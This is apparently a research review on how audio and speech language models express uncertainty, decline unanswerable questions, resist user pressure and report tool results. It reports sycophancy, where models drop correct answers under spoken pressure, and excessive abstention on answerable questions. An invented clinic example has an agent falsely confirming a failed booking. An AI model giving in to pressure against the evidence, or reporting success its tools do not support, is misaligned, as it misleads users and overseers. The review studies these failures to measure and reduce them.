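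The table gives the AUROC of three of the five methods on three of the six tests. MMAU has questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. AQUA-Bench includes questions that cannot be answered from the clip, and the hallucination test has questions about sounds that may not be in the clip.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 71% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
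| MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 | 74% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AQUA-Bench, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| AQUA-Bench, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 76% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| AQUA-Bench, Audio Flamingo 3 | 18% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 89% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 89% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
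| Hallucination, Audio Flamingo 3 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

On MMAU and the three other general tests, semantic entropy beat predictive entropy for every model. Kuan and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer can be fluent, and therefore probable word by word, even if it has little to do with the audio. Asking the model several times and checking whether its answers change in meaning exposes some of these errors.

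The pattern did not hold on the other two tests. P(True) was the best method for Audio Flamingo 3 on AQUA-Bench, at 0.89, but the worst for the same model on the hallucination test, at 0.44. The second score is below chance, which means the model tended to be slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A developer who chose a method using ordinary questions could end up with one that fails on invented sounds.

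Where the scores work, they can help decide which answers to discard and which questions need more reasoning. When the researchers discarded Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's most uncertain answers on MMAU, a few at a time, accuracy on the remaining answers averaged 90% across all the steps, compared with 71% with nothing discarded. They also had the model reason step by step only on questions where it was uncertain. On MMAU, this raised accuracy from 71% to 76% and used 41% as many tokens as reasoning about every question. On MMAR, a harder test, it didn't help because step-by-step reasoning made that model's answers worse.

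Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers can also be inverted, so that greater agreement goes with more errors. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports this for audio questions answered by Gemini, and recommends checking any such score on a small labelled sample of each kind of input before using it.

### Taking away the audio or the question

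*Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, September 2026) made a wider comparison, covering Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio on five tests. Because models can favour some positions in a list of options, Grace and Wang moved the correct answer through every position. On AQUA-Bench, Audio Flamingo 3 was right 19.7% of the time when the correct answer came fifth and 54.5% when it came earlier. AQUA-Bench normally puts its "cannot answer" option fifth, so the 18% in the table above may be due more to that option's position than to a failure to notice unanswerable questions.

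The simplest score, the probability of the model's most likely first token, did best, with an average AUROC of 0.740. Discrete semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers, averaged 0.708. This seems to contradict Kuan and colleagues, who found that scores based on token probabilities were the weakest. The results probably differ because Grace and Wang told the models to begin with the letter of their chosen option, so the first token was the decision. Predictive entropy covers the whole answer, including wording unrelated to the choice.

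Asking models to check their own answers gave inconsistent results again. When Grace and Wang asked models on AQUA-Bench whether the audio supported the answer, the AUROC was 0.910 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 0.270 for Phi-4-Multimodal.

People who talk to an assistant don't usually give it a list of options, so the researchers also ran four of the tests without one. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The best confidence scores still separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.70. In this format, the most uncertain token in the answer was a better guide to whether the answer was right than the first token.

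Grace and Wang then removed either the question or the audio from the multiple-choice tests and kept the options. Without the question, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. If the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model given a recording of a dog can infer the question. Without the audio, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, and the AUROC of the first-token score fell by 0.108, compared with 0.010 without the question.

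The models became less certain without the audio, and their average discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.67. But they also gave more wrong answers, and the scores became less useful for identifying them.

Contradictory evidence can have even less effect on confidence than missing evidence. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio and SeaLLMs-Audio with written text that contradicted the audio clip. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the models were at least as confident as they were with matching text. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that confidence also stayed high in ten models when the text, sound and picture did not match.

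A good internal score does not make a model good at judging its own answers either. Grace and Wang showed models their previous answer along with its uncertainty score and asked them to revise it. Numerical feedback lowered accuracy by 10.4 to 12.3 points, and by as much as 23.6 points when the models reasoned first. A developer who wants a voice assistant to hedge when its internal confidence is low will probably need to train that behaviour or build a separate step for it.

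### Measured calibration in audio models

Kuan and colleagues calculated expected calibration error (ECE) in a smaller analysis of the two Qwen2.5-Omni models, using P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then sampled 100 answers to estimate how often it would answer correctly.

On MMAU, the 7B model had an ECE of 0.054 and the 3B model 0.104. On MMSU, another test, the 7B model was much less well calibrated on perception questions (0.212) than on reasoning questions (0.041). Its calibration was worst on recognising emotions in a voice (0.227). Most of the calibration errors at high confidence were due to overconfidence. Kuan and colleagues conclude that the 7B model overestimates its hearing more than its reasoning. This may not apply to other models, since the 3B model showed the reverse pattern on MMSU, with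 an ECE of 0.093 on perception and 0.170 on reasoning.

The 3B model's ECE on all of MMSU was 0.044, lower than on either half. This can happen because overconfidence on one kind of question cancels underconfidence on another when both fall in the same bin. Pooling typed and spoken questions could hide miscalibration in the same way, so a tester should report ECE separately for each.

These figures also illustrate how calibration and ranking differ. Grace and Wang measured an AUROC of just 0.582 for P(IK) on MMAU with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model with the low ECE of 0.054. The two experiments had different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's average confidence was fairly close to its overall accuracy, even though its scores barely distinguished the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

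### Overconfident transcription

A cascade has a second source of overconfidence, because the transcription model can assign high probability to the wrong words. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed 400 recorded sentences with speech-like noise at 29 volumes and ran them through Whisper. They called a token overconfident if it was wrong and Whisper gave it a probability of at least 0.7.

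In mild noise, with speech 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, 5.0% of all tokens were overconfident errors. When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, the share was 11.1%. The researchers had already removed transcripts that looked made up, so these figures leave out some of Whisper's worst failures.

Whisper's error rate climbed quickly once the noise became louder than the speech, but its ECE stayed fairly stable until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder, which suggests that its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy up to that point. In louder noise, its confidence stayed too high. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to find tokens whose confidence was probably too high and lower it, which cut the ECE in heavy noise from 0.086 to 0.036.

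Giving these probabilities to a cascade's text model, which normally receives only the words, might help less than expected. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) used low confidence to flag likely mistakes in transcripts from several systems. The flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors, and 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. A text model that hedged on every flagged word would hedge needlessly about half the time and miss about half the mistakes.

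*Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024), an early attempt to combine transcription confidence with a text model, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct Whisper's transcripts. On clear recordings, this cut the word error rate of the smallest Whisper model from 8.51% to 6.65% but raised that of the largest from 3.11% to 3.34%.

*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that transcription errors lowered accuracy by about the same amount in text models of different ability, so a better model didn't recover what the transcript lost. A single wrong character could change the question. Adding a disclaimer to the prompt changed the share of exactly correct answers by between −3.5 and +0.6 points across three models. These figures cover only accuracy, so the disclaimer might still have made the answers more tentative.

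Speech language models can also fail to detect their own mishearing. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues at Apple (2026) added noise to recordings and asked Qwen2-Audio whether it would transcribe each one without mistakes. It usually answered yes, even for recordings it transcribed badly. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example first helped only a little.

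The title of that paper refers to a different finding. The researchers trained a small classifier on the output of the model's speech encoder to sort recordings into four levels of transcription quality. It chose the right level 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% when using the average probability of the words in the model's transcript. On voices and noises new to the classifier, the figures were 79.6% and 68.3%.

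So the model contained information about the sound quality but did not use it when asked about its own hearing. An assistant with such a classifier could ask the caller to repeat an unclear question before answering. The classifier predicts only transcription errors, so it would not help when the model transcribes the question correctly but lacks the knowledge to answer it.

### The comparison that is missing

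Most of the audio-model experiments above pair an audio clip with a written question. They show how confidence behaves when a model has to interpret sound, but not when someone asks it a factual question aloud, such as what the capital of Mongolia is. No published study appears to have compared the calibration of a model's verbalised confidence on the same questions in typed and spoken form.

A few studies come close to testing whether calibration carries over from text to audio. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) had models estimate how likely a statement was, given a text or a recording, and compared their estimates with human ones. The average squared error of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 0.114 for text and 0.143 for audio. But the texts and recordings came from different datasets, so the audio items may simply have been harder.

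*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) uses matched questions in text and speech. For four that a model answered correctly in text and incorrectly in speech, it traces the probability of the right answer through the model's layers. At the last layer, that probability was much higher in text for one question (0.90 compared with 0.22), much higher in speech for another (0.90 compared with 0.35), and nearly equal for the other two. The wrong spoken answers therefore did not consistently coincide with a lower probability for the right answer, but four selected questions are far too few to measure calibration.

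The closest equivalent to the missing experiment uses pictures. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same problems as text and as pictures, such as a function written as an equation or drawn as a graph, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Nine of the ten were worse calibrated with pictures. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.131 with text to 0.216 with pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 0.200 to 0.431. On mathematics alone, InternVL3-78B's rose from 0.007 to 0.339. The exception was o3, a model trained to reason with images, whose ECE fell from 0.081 to 0.037.

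Accuracy also dropped on the mathematical pictures, which fits the pattern in the invented example at the start of this section. Speech might reduce accuracy less, because a spoken question contains the same words as a typed one, whereas a model has to interpret a graph before reasoning about it.

Adding a new kind of input may also harm calibration on typed questions. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) notes that models trained to handle images can be much worse calibrated on text-only tasks than the text models they started from. If speech training has the same effect, only a comparison with the original text model (T1 against T2) would reveal it.

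The missing experiment would need to use identical instructions for text and speech. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows why, using text alone. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models and measured the probability of each answer, changing only the text before it. Average confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. If the spoken version of a question came with an extra written instruction, as it did in some of the refusal experiments, that instruction alone could create a gap between the two versions. The same models' verbalised confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, so some open models have little calibration to lose in moving to speech.

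*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) first used synthetic speech to test whether models notice that a recording does not contain the answer. A cascade did well, giving unfounded answers 2.5% of the time and wrongly declining 6.7% of the time. On natural speech, both the cascade and the speech language models failed the same test.

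## Admitting ignorance and keeping a true answer under pressure

As with refusal, a tester can score abstention and sycophancy from a model's answers alone. Sycophancy means changing or shading an answer to agree with the user against the evidence. A simple count can mislead in both cases, because a model can avoid inventing answers by declining every question and avoid giving in to pressure by never changing an answer.

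### The cost of declining too often

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, 50 of which have no answer, and a model declines all 100. Its recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declines, is a perfect 100%. Its precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified, is only 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that declines every question is useless, yet it scores 0.67, not far below the 0.75 of a model that declines 30 of the unanswerable questions and answers everything else. A tester therefore also needs the accuracy on answerable questions, which is zero for the first model.

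*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applied these measures to 20 text models, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise, lacked a necessary detail or depended on personal opinion. The models seldom abstained needlessly, but their recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on a medical one. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

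*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small text model that runs on the user's own device. The model abstained on 30.9% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist, and invented an answer to the rest. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. Three other small models invented answers 43 to 62 percentage points less often. Because text models differ in how often they abstain, showing that speech reduces abstention requires a typed baseline from the same model.

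### Teaching an audio model to say "I don't know"

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, tried to make Qwen2-Audio decline questions it would get wrong. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMAU, split about evenly between speech, music and other sounds. The questions and options were written, and only the clips were audio. Without special instruction, the model never declined and got 55.6% right.

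The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest added one sentence telling the model to output "IDK" if it didn't know. The second also gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the third, which they call a task agent, the model labelled the clip as speech, music or sound, transcribed or described it, and then answered the question with that text added to its prompt.

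They also fine-tuned the model. They ran each question five times and kept the correct answer as the training target only if the model was right every time. Otherwise the target was "IDK", as it was for 63.5% of the questions.

All four methods cut wrong answers from 44.4% of questions to between 31.9% and 33.4%, while accuracy fell by only two to four percentage points. On SALMONN, another audio model, the simple prompt cut wrong answers from 53.4% to 11.5%, but accuracy fell from 43.6% to 18.3%.

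Ma and colleagues call the share of questions without a wrong answer "truthfulness". A model that declines everything gets 100% on this measure, and SALMONN's score rose from 46.6% to 88.5%. A second score, called reliability, corrects for this. With r as the share of questions the model declines:

reliability = r × accuracy + (1 − r) × truthfulness

Declining everything now gives 0, and SALMONN's score falls from 46.5% to 39.2%. But Ma and colleagues show that a model can still raise its reliability by declining at random. They propose the Reliability Gain Index (RGI), which compares the model's answers before and after a change:

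RGI = log₁₀ (share of wrong answers removed ÷ share of right answers lost)

The table shows this calculation for a model that starts with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, so its reliability is 50%. The first row is the researchers' own example.

| Behaviour after the change | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Reliability | RGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines at random | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 56% | 0 |
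| Declines selectively | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 64% | 0.60 |
| Declines selectively but rarely | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 54% | 0.60 |
| Declines everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0% | 0 |

A model gets no credit on the index for declining questions at random or declining all of them. However, the index is a ratio, so a model that declines only five questions can score as well as one that declines 25. It is most useful alongside the share of questions declined.

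For Qwen2-Audio, the published index was 0.16 with the simple prompt, 0.15 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.23 with the task agent and 0.26 after training. These figures appear to have been calculated from shares of all questions, although the index is defined using shares of the right and wrong answers. Correcting this would add about 0.1 to each figure, so the methods would still do better than chance.

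Under the same interpretation, the simple prompt made the model decline 94 of the 444 questions it had got wrong and 56 of the 556 it had got right. It was about twice as likely to decline a question it had got wrong, but it still answered most of those. The index also includes 96 answers that changed from wrong to right and 75 that changed from right to wrong, although neither is abstention.

The researchers then trained the model on one kind of audio and tested it on the other two. The index was positive in all six combinations, from 0.15 (trained on music, tested on speech) to 0.36 (trained on music, tested on other sounds). But the model declined less often on kinds of audio it hadn't been trained on. After training on speech, it declined 57% of speech questions but only 12% of those about music or other sounds.

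Ma and colleagues conclude that knowing when to decline is a "meta ability" that transfers between kinds of audio. Their experiment shows transfer among speech, music and other sounds, but it did not test transfer from text to speech. To test that, a researcher would have to use typed questions to teach a model when to decline, then ask it similar questions aloud.

### Three ways a question can lack an answer

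A model may decline one kind of unanswerable question and not another. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, changed ordinary multiple-choice questions about audio in three ways:

- **The right option is missing.** The clip is a dog barking, but the animals on offer are a cat, a bird, a lion and a frog.
- **The options are of the wrong kind.** The model has to name an instrument, but the options are moods.
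- **The audio can't settle the question.** The model hears a bark and has to say what colour the dog is.

In each case the correct choice is "none of the above" or "unanswerable". Kuan and Lee count an altered question only if the model answered the original correctly, so a model that can't recognise a bark doesn't get credit for rejecting a list of animals. A model that declined everything would fail all the originals, so none of its altered questions would count. The table gives percentages for the part of the test built from MMAU.

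| Model | Original questions | Right option missing | Options of the wrong kind | Audio can't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.4 | 28.3 | 77.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, reasoning first | 75.4 | 59.3 | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 79.3 | 48.5 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, reasoning first | 79.3 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71.4 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 69.4 | 37.2 | 71.9 | 91.3 |

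Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio usually noticed when a question made no sense for the clip, but they tended to pick a wrong option when the right one was missing. Audio Flamingo 3 had the most trouble with questions that couldn't be answered from the audio. The bias against last-placed options that Grace and Wang found may partly explain this.

Kuan and Lee told three models to reason first about whether the question was answerable, and this helped all three. Reasoning training, by contrast, has been found to reduce abstention in text models, perhaps because it mostly uses problems that have an answer and so teaches a model to find one regardless. Uncertainty scores are a less dependable remedy, because Kuan and colleagues found that the most effective score on AQUA-Bench varies from model to model.

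AQUA-Bench has limited bearing on voice assistants. Its questions are written, three of its four parts contain no spoken words, and an option such as "none of the above" makes it clear that the model may decline. It has no text version for comparison. The commercial models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Recordings of real people and questions with false premises

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* tests models without giving them a list of possible answers. The model receives a recorded passage and a written question about it. On the first test set, which was synthetic, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions. Adding an instruction that told the model what to reply if the audio lacked the information cut this to 17.5%. But the model then declined to answer 61.7% of the questions it could have answered from the recording.

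The researchers next used recordings of 40 people reading questions aloud, including unanswerable ones that human writers had made to look answerable. With the instruction in place, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 69.8% of the unanswerable questions, and a cascade did so for 67.7%. The cascade declined 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

A smaller test kept the questions and passages the same and changed only the voice. The cascade's rate of invented answers rose from 11.1% with a synthetic voice to 65.9% with human ones. The rate for Qwen2-Audio was 78.6% with the synthetic voice and 72.2% with human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the cascade's increase to transcription errors, such as "Monterey" becoming "Ontario". An abstention test that uses only synthetic speech can therefore make a cascade look much safer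 than it is.

The synthetic half of this comparison is also the closest thing to a text baseline. Given transcripts of clear synthetic speech, the cascade's text model invented answers to 11.1% of the questions, while Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 78.6% of the same questions. The two systems use different text models, so this gap reflects the quality of the models as well as the difference between transcripts and audio.

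*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on false premises, using 12,000 written questions about 3,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds. Some questions misdescribed the clip, for example by asking how often a cat meowed in a recording of a doorbell. Others got outside facts wrong, such as calling Alberta a US state, or asked for details nobody could know, such as which microphone made the recording. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any unsupported claim.

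Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, hallucinated in 36.5% of its answers overall, but in 14.7% of those about speech. When a question misdescribed what a speaker said, the rate was 9.5%. All ten models in the test hallucinated least on speech clips, probably because spoken words are easier to check against a question than musical details.

Qwen2.5-Omni had an overall hallucination rate of 36.1%, almost the same as Gemini's, but declined to answer about three quarters of the questions about outside facts when the clip was speech or an everyday sound. A model that answered "I can't tell" every time would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so Soi and colleagues also report how often each model declined, gave an answer or accepted a false premise. On music, Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni declined about equally often, but Gemini accepted fewer false premises.

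These abstention tests all use written questions, as do most of the confidence experiments, so they don't show whether a model that declines to answer a typed question would also decline when a caller asks it aloud.

### Four kinds of pressure

The evidence on sycophancy includes a typed baseline. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, built SYAUDIO, a set of 4,319 multiple-choice questions. It draws on two audio benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, and adds 1,319 arithmetic problems and 1,000 moral scenarios that the researchers converted to synthetic speech. They first recorded each model's answer and then applied four kinds of pressure:

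- **Negative feedback**, in three strengths, from wondering whether there is a better answer to rejecting the answer outright.
- **"Are you sure?"**, in which the user doubts the answer but doesn't propose another.
- **A suggested answer**, in which the user proposes a different option while admitting to being unsure.
- **Mimicry**, in which the request itself assumes an answer. For instance, the user asks the model to analyse a recording "about" finding the keys, when the man in it is going to open a door.

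The misleading susceptibility score (MSS) measures how often pressure dislodges a right answer, and the correction receptiveness score (CRS) measures how often a wrong answer becomes right:

MSS = initially right answers that changed ÷ all initially right answers

CRS = initially wrong answers that became right ÷ all initially wrong answers

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect MSS of 0, but its CRS is also 0, so the two scores should be read together. The prompts did not allow "I don't know" as a reply, so the test can't show whether pressure would make a model drop its answer and abstain.

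In the main experiment, the questions were spoken but the pressure was typed. Mimicry was the most harmful on average. On MMAR, it changed between 40% and 73% of the right answers given by the five models. The stronger models' arithmetic answers were more stable. A suggested wrong answer changed 1.3% of GPT-4o-Mini-Audio's right answers to arithmetic problems, 1.7% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's and 3.4% of Qwen2.5-Omni's, compared with 45.6% of Qwen2-Audio's and 34.3% of Audio Flamingo 3's.

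MSS counts any change of answer, even to one the user never proposed. Yao and colleagues therefore checked how often the new answer matched the user's suggestion under two kinds of pressure, mimicry and suggested answers. In 14 of 18 combinations of model, question set and pressure, more than 60% of the new answers matched. If the model had picked among the other three options at random, about a third would have matched.

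### When the pressure is spoken too

Yao and colleagues tested the arithmetic problems and moral scenarios with every combination of typed or spoken questions and typed or spoken pressure. The table shows the MSS as a percentage, averaged over both question sets and all kinds of pressure.

| Question and pressure | Qwen2-Audio | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
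| Both typed | 34.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 14.1 |
| Typed question, spoken pressure | 42.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.4 |
| Spoken question, typed pressure | 45.1 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 18.5 |
| Both spoken | 80.2 | 20.5 | 23.9 | 41.5 |

Changing only the question or only the pressure to speech had a modest effect. When both were spoken, as in a conversation with a voice assistant, the average score was almost three times as high as when both were typed. The two stronger models, which rarely gave way in text, changed about a fifth to a quarter of their right answers. On average, though, models accepted corrections less often, with CRS falling from 30.6% when everything was typed to 22.7% when everything was spoken.

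This is some of the most direct evidence that a form of honesty weakens in speech, but confusion may account for some of the effect. A model that picked one of four options at random would change 75% of its right answers and correct 25% of its wrong ones. With everything spoken, Qwen2-Audio changed 80.2% and corrected 26.0%, which looks more like losing track of the question than agreeing with the user. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini changed far fewer answers, so random guessing can't explain most of their behaviour. The check on whether new answers matched the user's suggestion covers only typed pressure, so it can't separate agreement from confusion when everything is spoken.

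The fully spoken test was also small. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio's arithmetic scores are consistent with a sample of 100 problems, three of which it first got wrong, so its CRS for arithmetic depends on three answers. The table lists a GPT "family", so the typed and spoken figures may come from different versions of the model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Synthetic voices seem to be a smaller concern. Three people recorded 100 of the arithmetic problems, and Qwen2-Audio's average MSS was 70.0% with their voices and 70.2% with the synthetic one. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio's averages were 1.0% and 2.1%, respectively. However, the three people didn't record the parts that pressure the model, so the check doesn't show how models respond to a person who sounds annoyed or certain.

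Yao and colleagues also varied the speed of the spoken pressure for Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-Mini-Audio. The share of right answers that the models changed fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points at half speed and rose by 1.7 points at one and a half times normal speed. About one in six combinations went against this trend. Café and forest noise had no consistent effect.

### Training a model to hold its ground

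Adding a sentence that told the model to be cautious about the user's opinion helped moderately in several cases, but mimicry remained a problem. Fine-tuning worked better. Yao and colleagues made 5,000 training examples, three quarters of which rewarded keeping a correct answer under misleading pressure. The rest rewarded accepting a valid correction, which should make a model less likely to reject corrections indiscriminately.

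After this training, the share of right answers that Qwen2-Audio changed when the user suggested another option fell from 54.8% to 35.4% on MMAU. On MMAR, the share it changed when asked "Are you sure?" fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. The same examples lowered MSS for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni in all 48 combinations of model, question set and pressure, by an average of 3.8 points, and raised their CRS by an average of 1.8 points. Accuracy before any pressure fell by an average of 0.7 points across the three models.

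These gains all come from tests in which the pressure was typed. Yao and colleagues did not report whether the trained models keep true answers when the user argues aloud, the condition in which the original models changed the most answers.

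## Tool use in simulated spoken conversations

A voice agent that can cancel a booking or freeze a bank card needs to be honest about both what it knows and what it has done. Researchers test such agents mostly in simulated phone calls, in which one program plays the caller and another records every action the agent takes. These tests provide evidence about abstention and false reports, and a little about refusal. They don't measure calibration, because they don't record how confident the agent was.

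### From a spoken request to a spoken result

Before any conversation, the developer gives the agent written instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name and fields, called arguments, for the agent to fill in. If a patient phones a clinic to move appointment 4150 to Thursday, the agent has to choose the rescheduling tool and fill in the appointment number and the day. Other software runs the tool and returns a result, such as "moved" or "not found", and the agent tells the patient what happened.

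Honesty matters at several points in this process. If the number was unclear, the agent should ask for it again. If no tool can do what the patient wants, it should say so. Once a tool has run, the agent should report only what the result supports. (A result can also contain unsafe instructions, but resisting those is a matter of refusal.)

*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it, and confirming what happened afterwards. Many tests check only whether the agent produced the right call, so they can't detect when it falsely reports the result.

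### How one misheard number can end

Suppose the agent hears 4115 instead of 4150 and calls the rescheduling tool with the wrong number. The invented table below compares three possible endings:

- **Honest failure.** The tool returns "not found", and the agent says that it couldn't move the appointment.
- **False confirmation.** The tool returns "not found", but the agent says, "You're all set for Thursday."
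- **Sincere mistake.** Number 4115 belongs to another patient, the tool moves that appointment, and the agent reports success.

| What the tester checks | Honest failure | False confirmation | Sincere mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the right tool | pass | pass | pass |
| The arguments were right | fail | fail | fail |
| The database ended in the right state | fail | fail | fail |
| The reply sounds like a completed task | fail | pass | pass |
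| The reply matches the tool's result | pass | fail | pass |

The checks on the arguments and the database detect the lost capability, but they score all three calls the same. A tester who reads only the transcript would prefer the false confirmation to the honest failure. The tester has to compare the reply with the tool's result to detect the false confirmation. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), which describes a voice agent, uses such a check and gives a reply zero if it claims success when the tool failed, returned nothing or never finished.

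The sincere mistake passes that check because the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. Reading the number back before acting would probably have revealed the mistake.

### Typed requests read aloud

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared typed and spoken tool use by converting two text benchmarks into speech and keeping the original answer keys. They used three text-to-speech programs, each with a male and a female voice. From the first benchmark, Confetti, they took 313 requests that each need a tool, converting only the user's latest request to audio and leaving the earlier conversation as text. The tool's name and numbers must match the answer key exactly, but text that is close in meaning gets partial credit.

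The seven models scored between 23.1 and 70.4 out of 100 in speech. The researchers also scored three of them on typed requests and in a cascade.

| Model | Typed | Spoken | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The modality gap (T2 against T3) ranged from 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni to 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5. However, as with refusals, similar totals can hide many changed results. Qwen3-Omni had the smallest gap but the most requests that failed only in speech. Of the 1,878 pairs of typed and spoken requests across the six voices, it got 329 exactly right when typed and wrong when spoken, compared with 254 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 229 for Gemini. Other requests must have done better when spoken, or lost only a little partial credit. Random word choice probably also accounts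 for some of the changes.

The most common error in these pairs was a wrong argument value, often because the model misheard it. These errors made up 57% of the failures for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. They reflect a loss of capability, although an agent could have avoided some of them by checking unclear details with the user.

Another 26% to 37% of the failures were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool, which are harder to interpret. Every request in this part of Confetti needs a tool, so a model that asks a question first is marked wrong. For example, when a user wanted a hotel in Portland, one model asked about dates and preferences, but the answer key required an immediate search. Some of the additional errors counted in speech may therefore reflect greater caution.

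Vague wording lowered scores much more than speech did. Laskar and colleagues rewrote the typed requests, replacing names, dates and numbers with phrases such as "that day", whose meaning a model could infer from the earlier conversation. Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2 to 37.6.

### Knowing when not to act

The second benchmark, When2Call, tests whether a model calls a tool only when it should. Its 300 requests come with a list of tools, and the model must call one, ask a follow-up question, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. This makes it the closest tool-use equivalent of the abstention tests.

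GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest F1 score in speech, at 71.9. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, which led on Confetti, came fourth with 63.4. A model that fills in tool calls accurately is therefore not necessarily good at deciding when to make them.

| Model | Called a tool when one was needed | Held back when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 74.1% | 58.8% |
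| Qwen3-Omni | 92.7% | 43.9% |

Qwen3-Omni called a tool in more than half of the cases where it should not have. If the user had left out a necessary detail, the model could only have made the call by omitting that detail or inventing it.

These results are limited evidence about honesty. Laskar and colleagues counted only whether the model called a tool, so a model that answered "I don't know" when it should have asked a question got full credit. They also published no When2Call scores for these models with typed input. The models may call tools just as hastily in text, in which case speech did not make them worse.

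Older spoken dialogue systems had an explicit method for deciding when to ask. According to *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), these systems used the recogniser's confidence to accept a request, confirm it with the caller or reject it, and some chose whichever action had the best expected result. The paper argues that current audio agents have largely abandoned this machinery. A simple version of the rule is to ask when

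(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action > cost of asking,

where p is the probability that the agent heard correctly. Suppose that moving the wrong appointment is 20 times as costly as asking the patient to repeat the number. The agent should then ask whenever p is below 95%. If it puts p at 97% when the true figure is 85%, it won't ask, and its expected loss will be three times the cost of asking. An agent therefore needs good calibration about its own hearing to know when to ask.

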